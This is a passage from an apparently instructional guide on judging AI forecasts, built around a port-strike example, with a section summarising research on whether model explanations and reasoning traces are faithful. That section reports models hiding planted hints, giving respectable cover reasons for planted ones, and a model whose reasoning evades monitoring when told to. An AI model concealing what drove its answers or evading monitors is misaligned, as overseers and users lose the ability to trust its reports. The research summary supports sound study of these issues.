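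If the firm has no such records, it can ask how wrong the estimate might be. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) work out the best threshold for a user who knows only the largest possible error and wants to limit the largest average loss that wrong choices could cause. If the original threshold is at least that far from both 0% and 100%, it should stay where it is. For the strike, the threshold therefore stays at 20% if the estimate could be off by up to 20 points, and the firm still waits at 8%.

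Low thresholds are different because a probability can't fall below zero, which limits how much too high an estimate can be. If the true threshold is t and the possible error, e, is larger than t, the user should act when the estimate is above 2t − e, or always if 2t − e is negative. With a threshold of 2% and an error of up to 3 points, the firm should buy the backup at any estimate above 1%. At an estimate of exactly 1%, the true chance could be anything from 0 to 4%. Buying the backup would waste $20,000 if the true chance were 0, and not buying it would cost $20,000 more on average than buying it if the true chance were 4%, so the two risks balance. If the error could be 4 points or more, the firm should buy the backup whatever the estimate.

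### When the plausible range crosses the threshold

The manager has no long record of her model's estimates. She thinks the 8% may be sound, but a slope of 0.5 is also plausible and would raise it to 23%. The 20% threshold lies between these two figures.

If she considers the two equally likely, her probability of a strike is their average, 15.5%, and waiting has the lower average cost. She would have to be more than 80% sure of the correction before rerouting became cheaper. But waiting would now cost $15,500 on average, so it is worth looking for a better option.

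She could buy information, and information about the strike is worth far more than information about the model. If she could learn for certain which slope was right, she would change her decision only if the slope was 0.5. She would then save $3,000, so the answer is worth $1,500 on average. If she could learn whether the strike will happen, she would pay for rerouting only if it was going to. Her average cost would fall to 15.5% of $20,000, or $3,100, a saving of $12,400. A phone call to the port won't settle the question completely, but even a partial answer could be worth thousands of dollars.

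She could also take a reversible step. The carrier might, for example, charge $2,000 to hold a place at another port for two days, by which time the union will have announced its ballot result. If that result settled the matter, her average cost would be $5,100, including the fee. She would gain nothing by paying the fee if no news were due in those two days.

If she can do neither before the evening, the choice depends on whether the firm can absorb a $100,000 loss. If it can, it should wait, because waiting costs less on average at a probability of 15.5%. If the loss would bankrupt the firm, it should reroute, which limits the loss to $20,000.

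## Whether the explanation reports how the number was reached

The manager's 8% estimate came with three reasons: the resumed talks, the union's two past settlements and the pay its members would lose by striking. Any of them may have had no effect on the number.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what produced the output. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), a study of chest X-ray software, distinguishes faithfulness from whether the explanation is factually correct and whether people find it convincing. An explanation can be correct and convincing without being faithful. For example, the three reasons given for the 8% could be true and sound convincing even if the number came mainly from an article about a different port.

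### Explanations, reasoning traces and summaries

The text that comes with an estimate may be an explanation written after the number, a reasoning trace written before it, or a summary of that trace. Any of them can omit what determined the number.

An explanation written after the number can't have influenced it. The X-ray software is designed to pick a finding, such as pneumonia, and then generate text to go with it. Much the same happens when the manager sees 8% and asks why. The model writes reasons that fit a low number, but those reasons may not be what made it low.

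A reasoning trace can influence the answer, because a model generates each token from all the text before it. But most of the computation behind each token never appears as text, and the model may already be more likely to give one answer than another before it writes anything.

A summary may also drop the one line of the trace that mattered. Users of commercial models often can't see the full trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) left closed models out of its experiments for this reason.

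### Planting a hint

Researchers can't look up what an answer depended on, so they create cases in which they already know. The usual experiment works as follows:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option B.
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Check whether the model's text acknowledges the hint.

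The two prompts differ only in the hint, so an explanation that gives just the merits of option B leaves out what changed the answer.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They compared similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The feature changed the models' answers, but their step-by-step reasoning didn't mention it. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that in this design the written reasoning stays roughly the same while the answer changes, so the reasoning alone can't have determined the answer.

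Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long trace isn't necessarily complete.

Young then tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The trace acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these answers for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The rate also varied by kind of hint, and was only 53.9% when the hint was someone's opinion. If a manager includes her own guess in the prompt, it may therefore shift the estimate without appearing in the reasons.

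These rates are rough. In earlier work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. For hints based on opinion, some of the classifiers agreed little more often than they would by chance. A ten-point gap between two models may therefore reflect how the researchers classified the texts.

Young also searched for keywords acknowledging the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is short and mostly consists of reasons for the chosen option. A keyword search can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

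Asking the model directly may not help. Hao and colleagues planted a sentence inside the reasoning trace itself, where the model would continue from it as if it were its own. For example, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and planted a reason to leave out Einstein. The extreme version of the reason was a hatred of humans, and the plausible version was that pseudo-scientific groups had exploited his name. They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him. They repeated this with 50 questions and counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the planted reason as the model's own:

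| Model | Left the item out, extreme reason | Disclosed the reason | Left the item out, plausible reason | Disclosed the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 1% | 86% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74% | 5% | 56% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92% | 18% | 93% | 71% |

When the models didn't disclose the planted reason, they often gave a respectable one instead, such as a diversity of fields. The disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low, because Hao and colleagues describe asking the follow-up question in every case, including those where the item was still on the list and there was no omission to explain. If they counted all of those cases as non-disclosure, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the plausible reason in about 63% of the cases where it had left the item out. This correction makes little difference to the rates for the extreme reasons, which all three models rarely disclosed.

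### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Another test checks whether the answer depends on the written steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues collected a model's reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut off each piece of reasoning after the first sentence, the second and so on, and asked for an answer each time. If the answer is the same with no reasoning as with all of it, it was probably fixed before the model wrote any reasoning.

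The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four, and the model has to work out what share of the population own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model continued from the mistake, got 6% and chose a wrong option, so the written arithmetic did determine its answer to that question.

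The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied on its written steps for questions it couldn't answer well without them. Reasoning raised its accuracy on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%, but it got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning. A set of logic questions fits this explanation less well, because the answers also depended on the reasoning even though it improved accuracy by only one point.

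The model dates from 2023, so the percentages don't carry over to current systems. If editing a step changes the answer, the step matters, but the test can't rule out that something the text never mentions matters too.

Splitting a question into parts may make a model's answer depend more on its stated reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that corrupting the reasoning changed the answer much more often when the model had first broken the question into sub-questions. This is mildly encouraging for forecasting systems such as Cassi's, which also work through sub-questions, but the experiment didn't involve forecasts.

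### Predicting the answer to a changed question

A faithful explanation should also help a reader predict how the model will answer a similar question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced a test of this, and *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

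Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One task was to decide from a short description whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers then took a similar patient from the same dataset, who differed in one or two features. Five other models predicted the first model's answer for the second patient, once without its explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

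(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictions were 70% right without the explanation and 79% right with it, the score would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

The scores ranged from 11% to about 37%, so every model's explanations helped. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. This is good evidence that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks, and that the explanations aren't entirely made up.

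However, the explanations produced less than half of the possible improvement, and some were harmful. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

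Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave explanations that were more useful for prediction. Lanham and colleagues had found that, on most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the written reasoning. These results are compatible, because a more capable model may need the written steps less and still be better at describing the criteria it applies.

People gained less from the explanations than the predictor models did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

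### Whether an incomplete trace is still useful

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from these tests. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) objects to treating a chain of thought (step-by-step written reasoning) as a way to see how a model works. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treat it this way, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that the hint experiments set too strict a standard. In those experiments, a trace counts as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint, but a model's internal computation isn't a sequence of sentences, and no readable text could list everything that affected it. A trace can therefore omit something without being false. Young cites a related argument by Baker and colleagues that a trace may help catch bad behaviour even if it isn't a full record of the computation.

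The reply is most convincing for tasks that a model can't do without writing the steps down. If the manager asks for the chance of at least one strike in twelve weeks at 8% a week, and the model has to write out the multiplication to get 63%, she can check the arithmetic for errors even though the trace omits other influences.

The reply is weaker when the user needs to know that nothing else affected the answer. If her own guess moved the estimate from 20% to 8%, a trace that omits the guess is misleading even if every sentence in it is true. Such omissions may also be harder to detect in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring.

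### What drives an AI forecast

A model can produce a probability without writing out any reasoning steps. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested how much these steps contribute to a forecast. They used two forecasting models built by Eternis, a company whose staff co-wrote the study. Each prompt contained a question about a future event and some news articles, and the models gave a short answer with a probability that it was right.

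When the researchers made the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, skip its reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section, it gave nearly the same confidence as it did with reasoning. The correlation between the questions' confidence rankings with and without reasoning was 0.90 on the main test set, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On 67% of the questions, the immediate answer matched the one the model most often gave after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and made the model settle on the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

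For these forecasts, then, the model mostly did not reach its number through the reasoning in the trace. That may be less true of systems that search the web as they reason, because early reasoning can determine which articles they find. A trace can also contain useful information even if it didn't produce the number. Yuan and colleagues got much of their improvement in accuracy from giving a second model the forecaster's written reasoning.

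Sarfati and colleagues then tested which articles affected the probabilities given by the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. They removed one article at a time from 354 questions, ran each version three times and averaged the probabilities. In 460 cases, removing the article moved the probability by more than 5 points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have between two runs of the same prompt, so a reader comparing the traces wouldn't have noticed that an article the probability depended on was gone.

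The 23% may be too high. An average of three runs is noisy, so some of the 5-point moves were probably chance, and in those cases the reasoning had no real change to reflect. The researchers also looked for changes in the reasoning by comparing words and characters, which could miss a small but important edit.

When they added a fake article instead, the model disclosed the article's influence much more often. It accepted and cited the misleading article on 81% of 489 questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 12. One likely explanation is that a fake article written to change the forecast stands out more than a genuine one among several. The result also shows that an explanation can accurately report a bad reason, since the model relied on almost any plausible article, whatever its quality.

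The model's internal activity revealed more than its reasoning did. A small classifier used this activity to estimate whether the answer was right. When the evidence changed, the classifier's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases, and in 79% of the cases where the reasoning hadn't changed. This could help developers audit a forecaster, but someone using a commercial chatbot can't see its internal activity.

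### Why reasons don't fix a number

Even a completely faithful list of reasons would seldom explain why the estimate was 8% and not 20%. A forecaster also needs a starting rate and a weight for each reason to turn the reasons into a probability, and explanations often include neither.

A reason's weight is how common the fact is before strikes, divided by how common it is before settlements. Suppose talks resume before 35% of strikes and 50% of settlements. The weight is 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.7, so learning that talks have resumed cuts the odds of a strike by 30%. If the three reasons don't overlap, the final odds are

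starting odds × weight 1 × weight 2 × weight 3.

If 20% of similar disputes end in a strike, the starting odds are 0.25. Three reasons with a weight of 0.7 each reduce them to 0.086, which is a probability of 8%. Other starting rates and weights give very different answers:

| Starting rate | Each reason cuts the odds by 30% | Each reason halves the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 3% |
| 45% | 22% | 9% |

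The manager's three reasons are equally consistent with all four results, but the firm would reroute at 22% and wait at the other three. The estimate is also uncertain because two of the reasons, resumed talks and past settlements, may both be signs of the same willingness to compromise. If they count as one reason, the 8% in the table becomes 11%.

Forecasting systems can also change the number after the reasoning is finished. The correction that Alur and colleagues apply to their averaged forecasts would turn 8% into 1.4% without changing the stated reasons. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* notes that two models can give similar probabilities after very different reasoning, so two systems that both give 8% may assess the dispute differently.

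The manager can ask for the missing figures in a new chat, without mentioning the 8%. She needs the share of similar disputes that end in a strike, and how common each of the three facts is before strikes and before settlements. She can then do the multiplication herself. If she gets 25%, the model's reasons, with these weights, don't lead to the number it gave. If she gets 8%, the match is only modest support for the explanation, because the model may have invented the weights. The starting rate is easier to check because she can compare it with the record of past disputes.

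### Removing a reason and asking again

The manager can also adapt Sarfati and colleagues' experiment to test the reasons directly. She needs to control what the model knows about the dispute, so she writes a short briefing and turns off web search. Otherwise the model could look up a fact she had deleted. The test then has five steps:

1. Put the relevant facts in the briefing, including the three cited reasons and some facts the explanation didn't mention. Tell the model to treat the briefing as true.
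2. Ask the precise question several times, using a new chat each time.
3. Delete one cited fact, leave everything else unchanged, and ask the same number of times.
4. Reverse that fact and ask again.
5. Do the same with the other cited facts, and with a few that the explanation left out.

The repeats are essential because estimates vary between runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that explanations can vary too, and cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make answers less accurate. The manager should therefore ask for an explanation in every version or in none.

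Suppose she gets these results:

| Briefing | Five estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 7%, 8%, 8%, 8%, 9% | 8% |
| Past settlements deleted | 8%, 9%, 9%, 9%, 10% | 9% |
| Past settlements reversed (the union struck both times) | 18%, 20%, 21%, 22%, 24% | 21% |
| Lost pay reversed (striking would cost members little) | 7%, 7%, 8%, 9%, 9% | 8% |
| Contract extension deleted (the explanation didn't mention it) | 16%, 18%, 19%, 20%, 22% | 19% |

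The union's record moves the estimate in the direction the explanation implies, and far enough to cross the 20% threshold. Deleting the record had little effect, perhaps because the model had learned about the union in training or by default gives most disputes a high chance of ending peacefully. She should therefore try reversing a fact as well as deleting it.

The lost pay made no difference to the model's 8% estimate. Members may well be unable to afford a strike, but she shouldn't count that among the reasons for the number. The contract extension affected the estimate a great deal, although the explanation never mentioned it.

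She needs to compare each change with the ordinary variation between runs. If single estimates have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of s × √(2/n). With five runs and a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is about 1.3 points. The rises to 21% and 19% are far too large to be chance, but the rise from 8% to 9% could easily be chance. On the question where Murphy's five runs had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be nearly 13 points, and she would need about 200 runs of each version to reduce it to 2 points.

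Deleting facts one at a time can also miss a reason that matters. If resumed talks and past settlements give the model much the same information, its estimate can stay at about 8% when she deletes either one. She should delete both together before concluding that neither had an effect.

The test shows how the model responds to her briefing, which may differ from how it produced the original 8%, especially if it searched the web that time. But it narrows what she has to check before the evening to two facts she can ask about when she phones the port. If the union has struck before, the model's estimate rises to 21%, and if the contract extension has fallen through, it may rise to about 19%.

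## Checking the evidence behind an explanation

Even if a model's explanation accurately describes how it reached its estimate, the reasons may be weak. The facts may be wrong, or true but barely relevant to the event. A user can check much of this with the cited sources and a calculator. FutureSearch's estimate of a 7% chance that the US rate of respiratory infections will halve by 2040 is a useful practice case, because anyone can compare its reasons with published research.

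### The common-cold forecast

Astral Codex Ten requested the forecast in July 2026, after some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started Intercept, a project to end respiratory infections. The system's summary described a chain of requirements that must all succeed together, and gave four reasons for doubt:

- More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of vaccine research have failed. Infections with rhinovirus, the most common cause of colds, fell only modestly during the COVID lockdowns and rebounded at once.
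- Intercept's products are at least five to seven years from the market, and its budget of under $500 million is probably far too small.
- People may not bother with regular nasal sprays for a mild illness. Air cleaning is expensive and the evidence for it is mixed, including a 2025 trial of ultraviolet lamps that found no significant reduction in infections.
- The US doesn't routinely count colds, so even a real halving would be hard to demonstrate.

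The number of viruses that cause colds is easy to confirm. It is a good reason to doubt that conventional vaccines, which target one virus or a few related ones, could halve the number of colds, but not to doubt that air cleaning could, because air cleaning removes viruses of every type. The summary also cites experts who expected no cold vaccine within five years, but the question allows 14 years.

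The claim about lockdowns is only partly right. *Respiratory virus circulation during the first year of the COVID‐19 pandemic* (Fine, Bazzi and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,606 people in Michigan households from March 2020 to June 2021. Rhinovirus illnesses fell by half compared with a similar period before the pandemic. Respiratory illnesses of all kinds fell from 76.9 to 39.4 a year per 100 people, so the halving in the question had already happened once, temporarily, in one group of families. *Impact of the COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions on influenza* (Huang, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports that New Zealand's laboratories detected 75% fewer rhinovirus infections than usual in the five months after lockdown. Some laboratories gave priority to COVID tests, which may have exaggerated the fall.

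The evidence for the rebound is better. In *Trends in respiratory virus circulation following COVID-19-targeted nonpharmaceutical interventions in Germany*, rhinovirus was the only respiratory virus to return to its earlier level by September 2020. *Circulating Trends of Influenza and Other Seasonal Respiratory Viruses* reports high rhinovirus and enterovirus activity among US military personnel throughout the 2020–21 season. In New Zealand, detections rose quickly as restrictions eased, but only from 5% of the usual number to 33%. These studies suggest that infections can halve when people change their behaviour drastically, and that rhinovirus comes back when they stop. This is a reason to doubt that people would keep up the necessary measures, which is a separate problem from the biology.

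Readers can check the claims about time and money on Intercept's page *Ending respiratory infections*. The five-to-seven-year timeline applies only to early-stage drugs. Intercept also plans to invest in drugs already in clinical trials, and expects results within three to four years from phase 2 trials, which give early evidence of whether a drug works. Most of the air-cleaning technology already exists. The $500 million is supposed to take drugs through phase 2, after which Intercept hopes pharmaceutical companies will pay for the rest. They may not, but the summary compared the budget with a much larger job than it is meant to fund.

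The summary didn't include the share of drugs at this stage that reach the market, or an estimate of how many infections a successful one would prevent. Intercept's targets allow a rough calculation. A drug that prevented 75% of infections and that 60% of people took would prevent 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%, of infections directly. Reduced transmission and cleaner air could bring the total above half, so a halving is possible in theory if the products come close to their targets and people adopt them by 2040. But Intercept set these targets for a project it is promoting, so they aren't forecasts.

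The summary's point about adoption is plausible, but it gives no figures. Intercept treats 60% as a realistic ceiling for a drug, and notes that only about 40% of US commercial buildings have fire sprinklers. The ultraviolet trial is probably the one that Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues describe in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*. In four Australian care homes, they recorded 227 infections in periods with the lamps on and 248 with them off. The infection rate was 9% lower with the lamps on, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 23% lower to 9% higher. An analysis that the researchers added later found 12% fewer infections. The trial is good evidence that these lamps don't halve infections in care homes, but it can't rule out a reduction of a fifth. The lamps were only in shared areas such as corridors and dining rooms, and results from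 care homes are a poor guide to schools and offices.

The difficulty of measuring colds should lower the estimate only if an unrecorded halving would count as "no". The outbreak-response centre CORI (2026) lists several existing US data sources, including emergency department visits and wastewater, but these don't directly count people who stay at home with a cold. Fine and colleagues counted them by emailing households every week and testing swabs from anyone who fell ill. They also avoided the distorted pandemic baseline by comparing their results with 2016–17. A national study of this kind is possible, though it would need funding.

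The question was also ambiguous. Astral Codex Ten notes that a forecaster would need to know whether it meant halving the number of colds or halving the number of people who catch one in a year. If colds occur at random and people average two a year, 86% of people catch at least one. Halving the average to one lowers that share only to 63%.

The summary's most serious omission is that it gives neither a base rate nor a probability for any of the requirements. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, an essay that introduced FutureSearch's approach, argues that forecasters' reasons and models are often more valuable than the final forecast. This summary gives reasons but no model. If there were four independent and equally likely requirements, each would need a probability of 51% to produce the 7% estimate, and removing the one about measurement would raise it to 14%. Some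 of the requirements may also be alternatives, since a very good nasal spray might succeed without air cleaning. Treating alternatives as if all were required makes success look too unlikely.

None of this shows that 7% is wrong. Few projects of this size succeed on schedule, and the true chance could easily be lower. But the four reasons would give a reader who started at 2% or 15% little cause to move their estimate towards 7%.

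### Three similar numbers

Preseen's 8.8% and the human superforecaster's 5 to 10% would independently confirm FutureSearch's estimate only if the three forecasters were unlikely to make the same mistakes. The two AI systems may be built on the same language model, and they search the same web. The human may also have used AI, as top forecasters already do, according to Telling the Future. Astral Codex Ten doesn't report how she did her research or whether she had seen the AI estimates.

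A simple formula shows how much shared errors matter. If n forecasters make errors of similar size, and r is the average correlation between those errors, then their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With three forecasters and a correlation of 0.8, which is only an illustration, this comes to 3 / 2.6, or about 1.15. The two extra estimates would add very little.

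Runs of one system can share even more. FutureSearch describes a procedure in which three model runs, two of them using Claude Opus, receive the same research dossier and the system reports their median. If the dossier leaves out an important study, all three runs will probably miss it. FutureSearch's user guide *Forecast* describes a further step that adjusts each answer to fit what the system has learned from thousands of other forecasts. By default, this step can draw on the user's own earlier forecasts. FutureSearch presents the resulting stability as a benefit, but someone who repeats a question to check the answer should turn this step off.

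Combining forecasts can still help. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), a FutureSearch study, averaged four agents' forecasts on 1,367 questions. The average had a Brier score of 0.125, compared with 0.130 for the best single agent (lower is better).

A user can judge whether two estimates are independent by comparing the evidence in their explanations. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes explanations from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch together for a set of questions, which allows this comparison. The systems made their forecasts on different dates, so they may also disagree because of news in between. For the cold forecast, a count of how often common infections have halved within 14 years would be a better check than another AI estimate, because it would use different evidence.

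### How weak evidence can look strong

FutureSearch's system cited 212 sources after five minutes. A person who spent five minutes on each would need nearly 18 hours to check them. The system may not have read every source in full. In Liptay and colleagues' tests, a typical agent took five or six minutes, saw 50 to 300 search snippets and read only 5 to 20 pages in full.

A long list of sources can also repeat the same finding. The Australian ultraviolet trial appeared in ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025), under a headline that the lamps don't reduce infections, in The Medical Republic's *UV light tech cuts respiratory infections in aged care*, and in Facilities Dive. An explanation that cited all three and the original article would have four sources but only one trial. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*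 covers a different trial, in which British researchers gave air filters to 48 care homes, compared them with 47 others and found no evidence that the filters reduced infections. This second trial adds more to the case against air cleaning than further articles about the Australian one would.

The two opposite headlines also show that a writer can use the same result to support either a high or a low estimate. The same is true of many reasons given in forecasts. "The deadline is close" could explain a low chance of a strike, because both sides are under pressure to settle, or a high one, because time is running out. If a fact is equally common before strikes and before settlements, its weight is 1 and it shouldn't change the odds. If the same sentence would fit just as well under an estimate of 60%, it doesn't support an estimate of 8%.

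An AI agent's search terms can limit the evidence it considers. Liptay and colleagues asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 whether Brazil's lower house would approve a bill on recycling and reuse by the end of 2025. The bill had stalled repeatedly, and the agent gave it a 30% chance. It had run 17 searches about the bill's number and progress, but none about the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host, which gave the government a strong reason to pass the bill. The house approved it 12 days before the summit. In another run, the agent learned about the summit but still gave only 35%, so it also gave the summit too little weight.

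An explanation can also quote a vivid detail but omit an important qualification. The same agent gave a 72% chance that Nigeria's university lecturers would declare a new nationwide strike of at least a week in late 2025. Its main evidence included the union president's warning that the next stage "will be total and there will be no going back". At the same press conference, he had said that the union would first meet to decide when to begin. The agent noted this in its working but left it out of its final reasoning. A stronger forecasting system gave 30%, partly because the two sides had made progress on five of the union's seven demands. No such strike followed, but the omission would have been a mistake even if one had.

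The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that adding detail can make an event seem more likely even though it makes the event less likely, which is called the conjunction effect. In 1982, they asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities on average, although a suspension with an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. Similarly, a story in which the dockworkers' leader storms out, the members vote that night and the port shuts on Thursday may seem more likely than "a strike", although each added detail makes it less likely.

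An explanation can also make an event look unlikely by giving reasons against an extreme version of it. Liptay and colleagues list this among the errors that expert forecasters found in the agent's work. For example, the existence of 200 cold viruses is a strong argument against ending colds, but the question was about halving colds. The experts reviewed 130 of the agent's least successful forecasts and found serious reasoning errors in 24. The rate among all 1,417 forecasts could be quite different, because the experts didn't review forecasts that turned out well despite bad reasoning.

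Finally, a cited page may not support the sentence it follows. Wu and colleagues measured this in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), which covers seven models and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, the sources it cited did not support about 30% of its individual statements. A language model did most of the checking, though doctors' assessments supported the results. GPT-4o is an old model and these were medical answers, so the rate for a current forecasting system could be much lower.

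A user can estimate how often a particular system gives bad citations by opening a random sample of them. If 30% are bad, the chance that every citation in the sample is sound is 17% for a sample of five (0.7⁵) and 3% for a sample of ten. Ten sound citations are therefore fairly reassuring, although they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

### Redoing the port arithmetic

The manager's earlier test suggested that the members' lost pay had no effect on the model's 8%, so she sets that reason aside. Suppose the model, when asked, gives a base rate of 20% and two weights. The union's two past settlements multiply the odds of a strike by 0.5, and the resumed talks multiply them by 0.7. The starting odds are 0.25, so the final odds are

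0.25 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.0875,

which is a probability of 8%. The arithmetic is right, so she checks what went into it.

She opens the article about the resumed talks and finds that nobody has confirmed them. A columnist had predicted they would resume because the union settled the last two times. The second reason therefore only restates the first, and she removes the 0.7.

She then looks up the base rate. In the port authority's records, 10 of the last 50 contract disputes ended in a strike, which matches the model's 20%. But the union has called a strike ballot this time, and of the 15 disputes with a ballot, six ended in a strike, or 40%. These are the possible results:

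| What she accepts | Odds of a strike | Probability | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% base rate, both reasons | 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.088 | 8% | wait |
| 20% base rate, settlements only | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 11% | wait |
| 40% base rate, both reasons | 0.667 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.233 | 19% | wait, narrowly |
| 40% base rate, settlements only | 0.667 × 0.5 = 0.333 | 25% | reroute |

The two corrections change her decision only when combined. At 25%, waiting costs $25,000 on average, which is $5,000 more than rerouting.

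The 40% is uncertain because it comes from only 15 disputes, which gives it a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The weights might also be different for disputes with a ballot, since a union that has settled before may be less likely to settle again once its members are voting. She can check how much these uncertainties matter by finding the base rate at which the probability reaches the 20% threshold. That base rate is about 42% with both reasons and 33% with the settlements alone. She therefore needs to know whether the base rate for disputes like this one is closer to 20% or 40%, and a more exact figure would help only if it were close to 33%.

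### A procedure for checking an explanation

The same steps work for most forecasts:

1. List the claims. Separate the facts from the conclusions the model draws from them, and group together any claims that depend on the same fact. Set aside claims that concern only how people will measure the event, unless they affect how the question will be settled.
2. Find the base rate in a source other than the model. Try a broad group of past cases and a narrower one that resembles the present case more closely. If they lead to different decisions, most of the remaining time should go into choosing between them.
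3. Open the sources that carry the most weight. Remove each reason from the calculation in turn, and start with the one whose removal changes the result most. Read the paragraphs around the cited passage for qualifications, check the date, and follow news articles back to the original document.
4. Ask for the strongest opposite case. The manager could open a new chat and ask for the best evidence that the terminal will close, without mentioning the 8%. FutureSearch warns users not to paste in numbers from earlier forecasts, because the system treats them as given.
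5. Redo the arithmetic with the claims that survived and any new facts, and compare the result with the decision threshold.

Some evidence supports considering the opposite case. In Liptay and colleagues' study, ways the forecast might be wrong were among the three most prominent features in 38% of the stronger system's explanations and 10% of the Opus agent's. But the stronger system used a fixed structure for its explanations, so this doesn't show that considering the opposite case made it more accurate. A model can also argue for almost anything on request, so the manager should use its answer as a list of facts to check, and shouldn't raise her estimate just because the case is well written.

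### What an expert can check

Someone with no knowledge of a field can redo the arithmetic and check whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether several articles describe the same study. Noticing that an important fact is missing is much harder. In the Nigerian case, the stronger system's forecast took into account that the union usually gives the government several weeks' grace after suspending a warning strike, and that universities close at Christmas. A reader who had checked every citation in the 72% forecast might have found no errors and still not known to ask about either fact.

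An expert is also better at choosing the base rate and the weights. A labour lawyer might know that port unions often call ballots as a bargaining tactic, so the 40% would be misleading if many of the ballots behind it came late in unusually bitter disputes. In the cold forecast, an epidemiologist would ask whether New Zealand's laboratories found less rhinovirus because fewer people were infected or because the laboratories were testing for something else. Huang and colleagues list the change in testing as a limitation of their study, but a lay reader who found that passage would still struggle to judge how much of the 75% fall the change could explain.

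The manager can ask someone who knows the port how disputes have usually ended once the union called a ballot, and what the model has left out. She doesn't need an expert to review the whole explanation.

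## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

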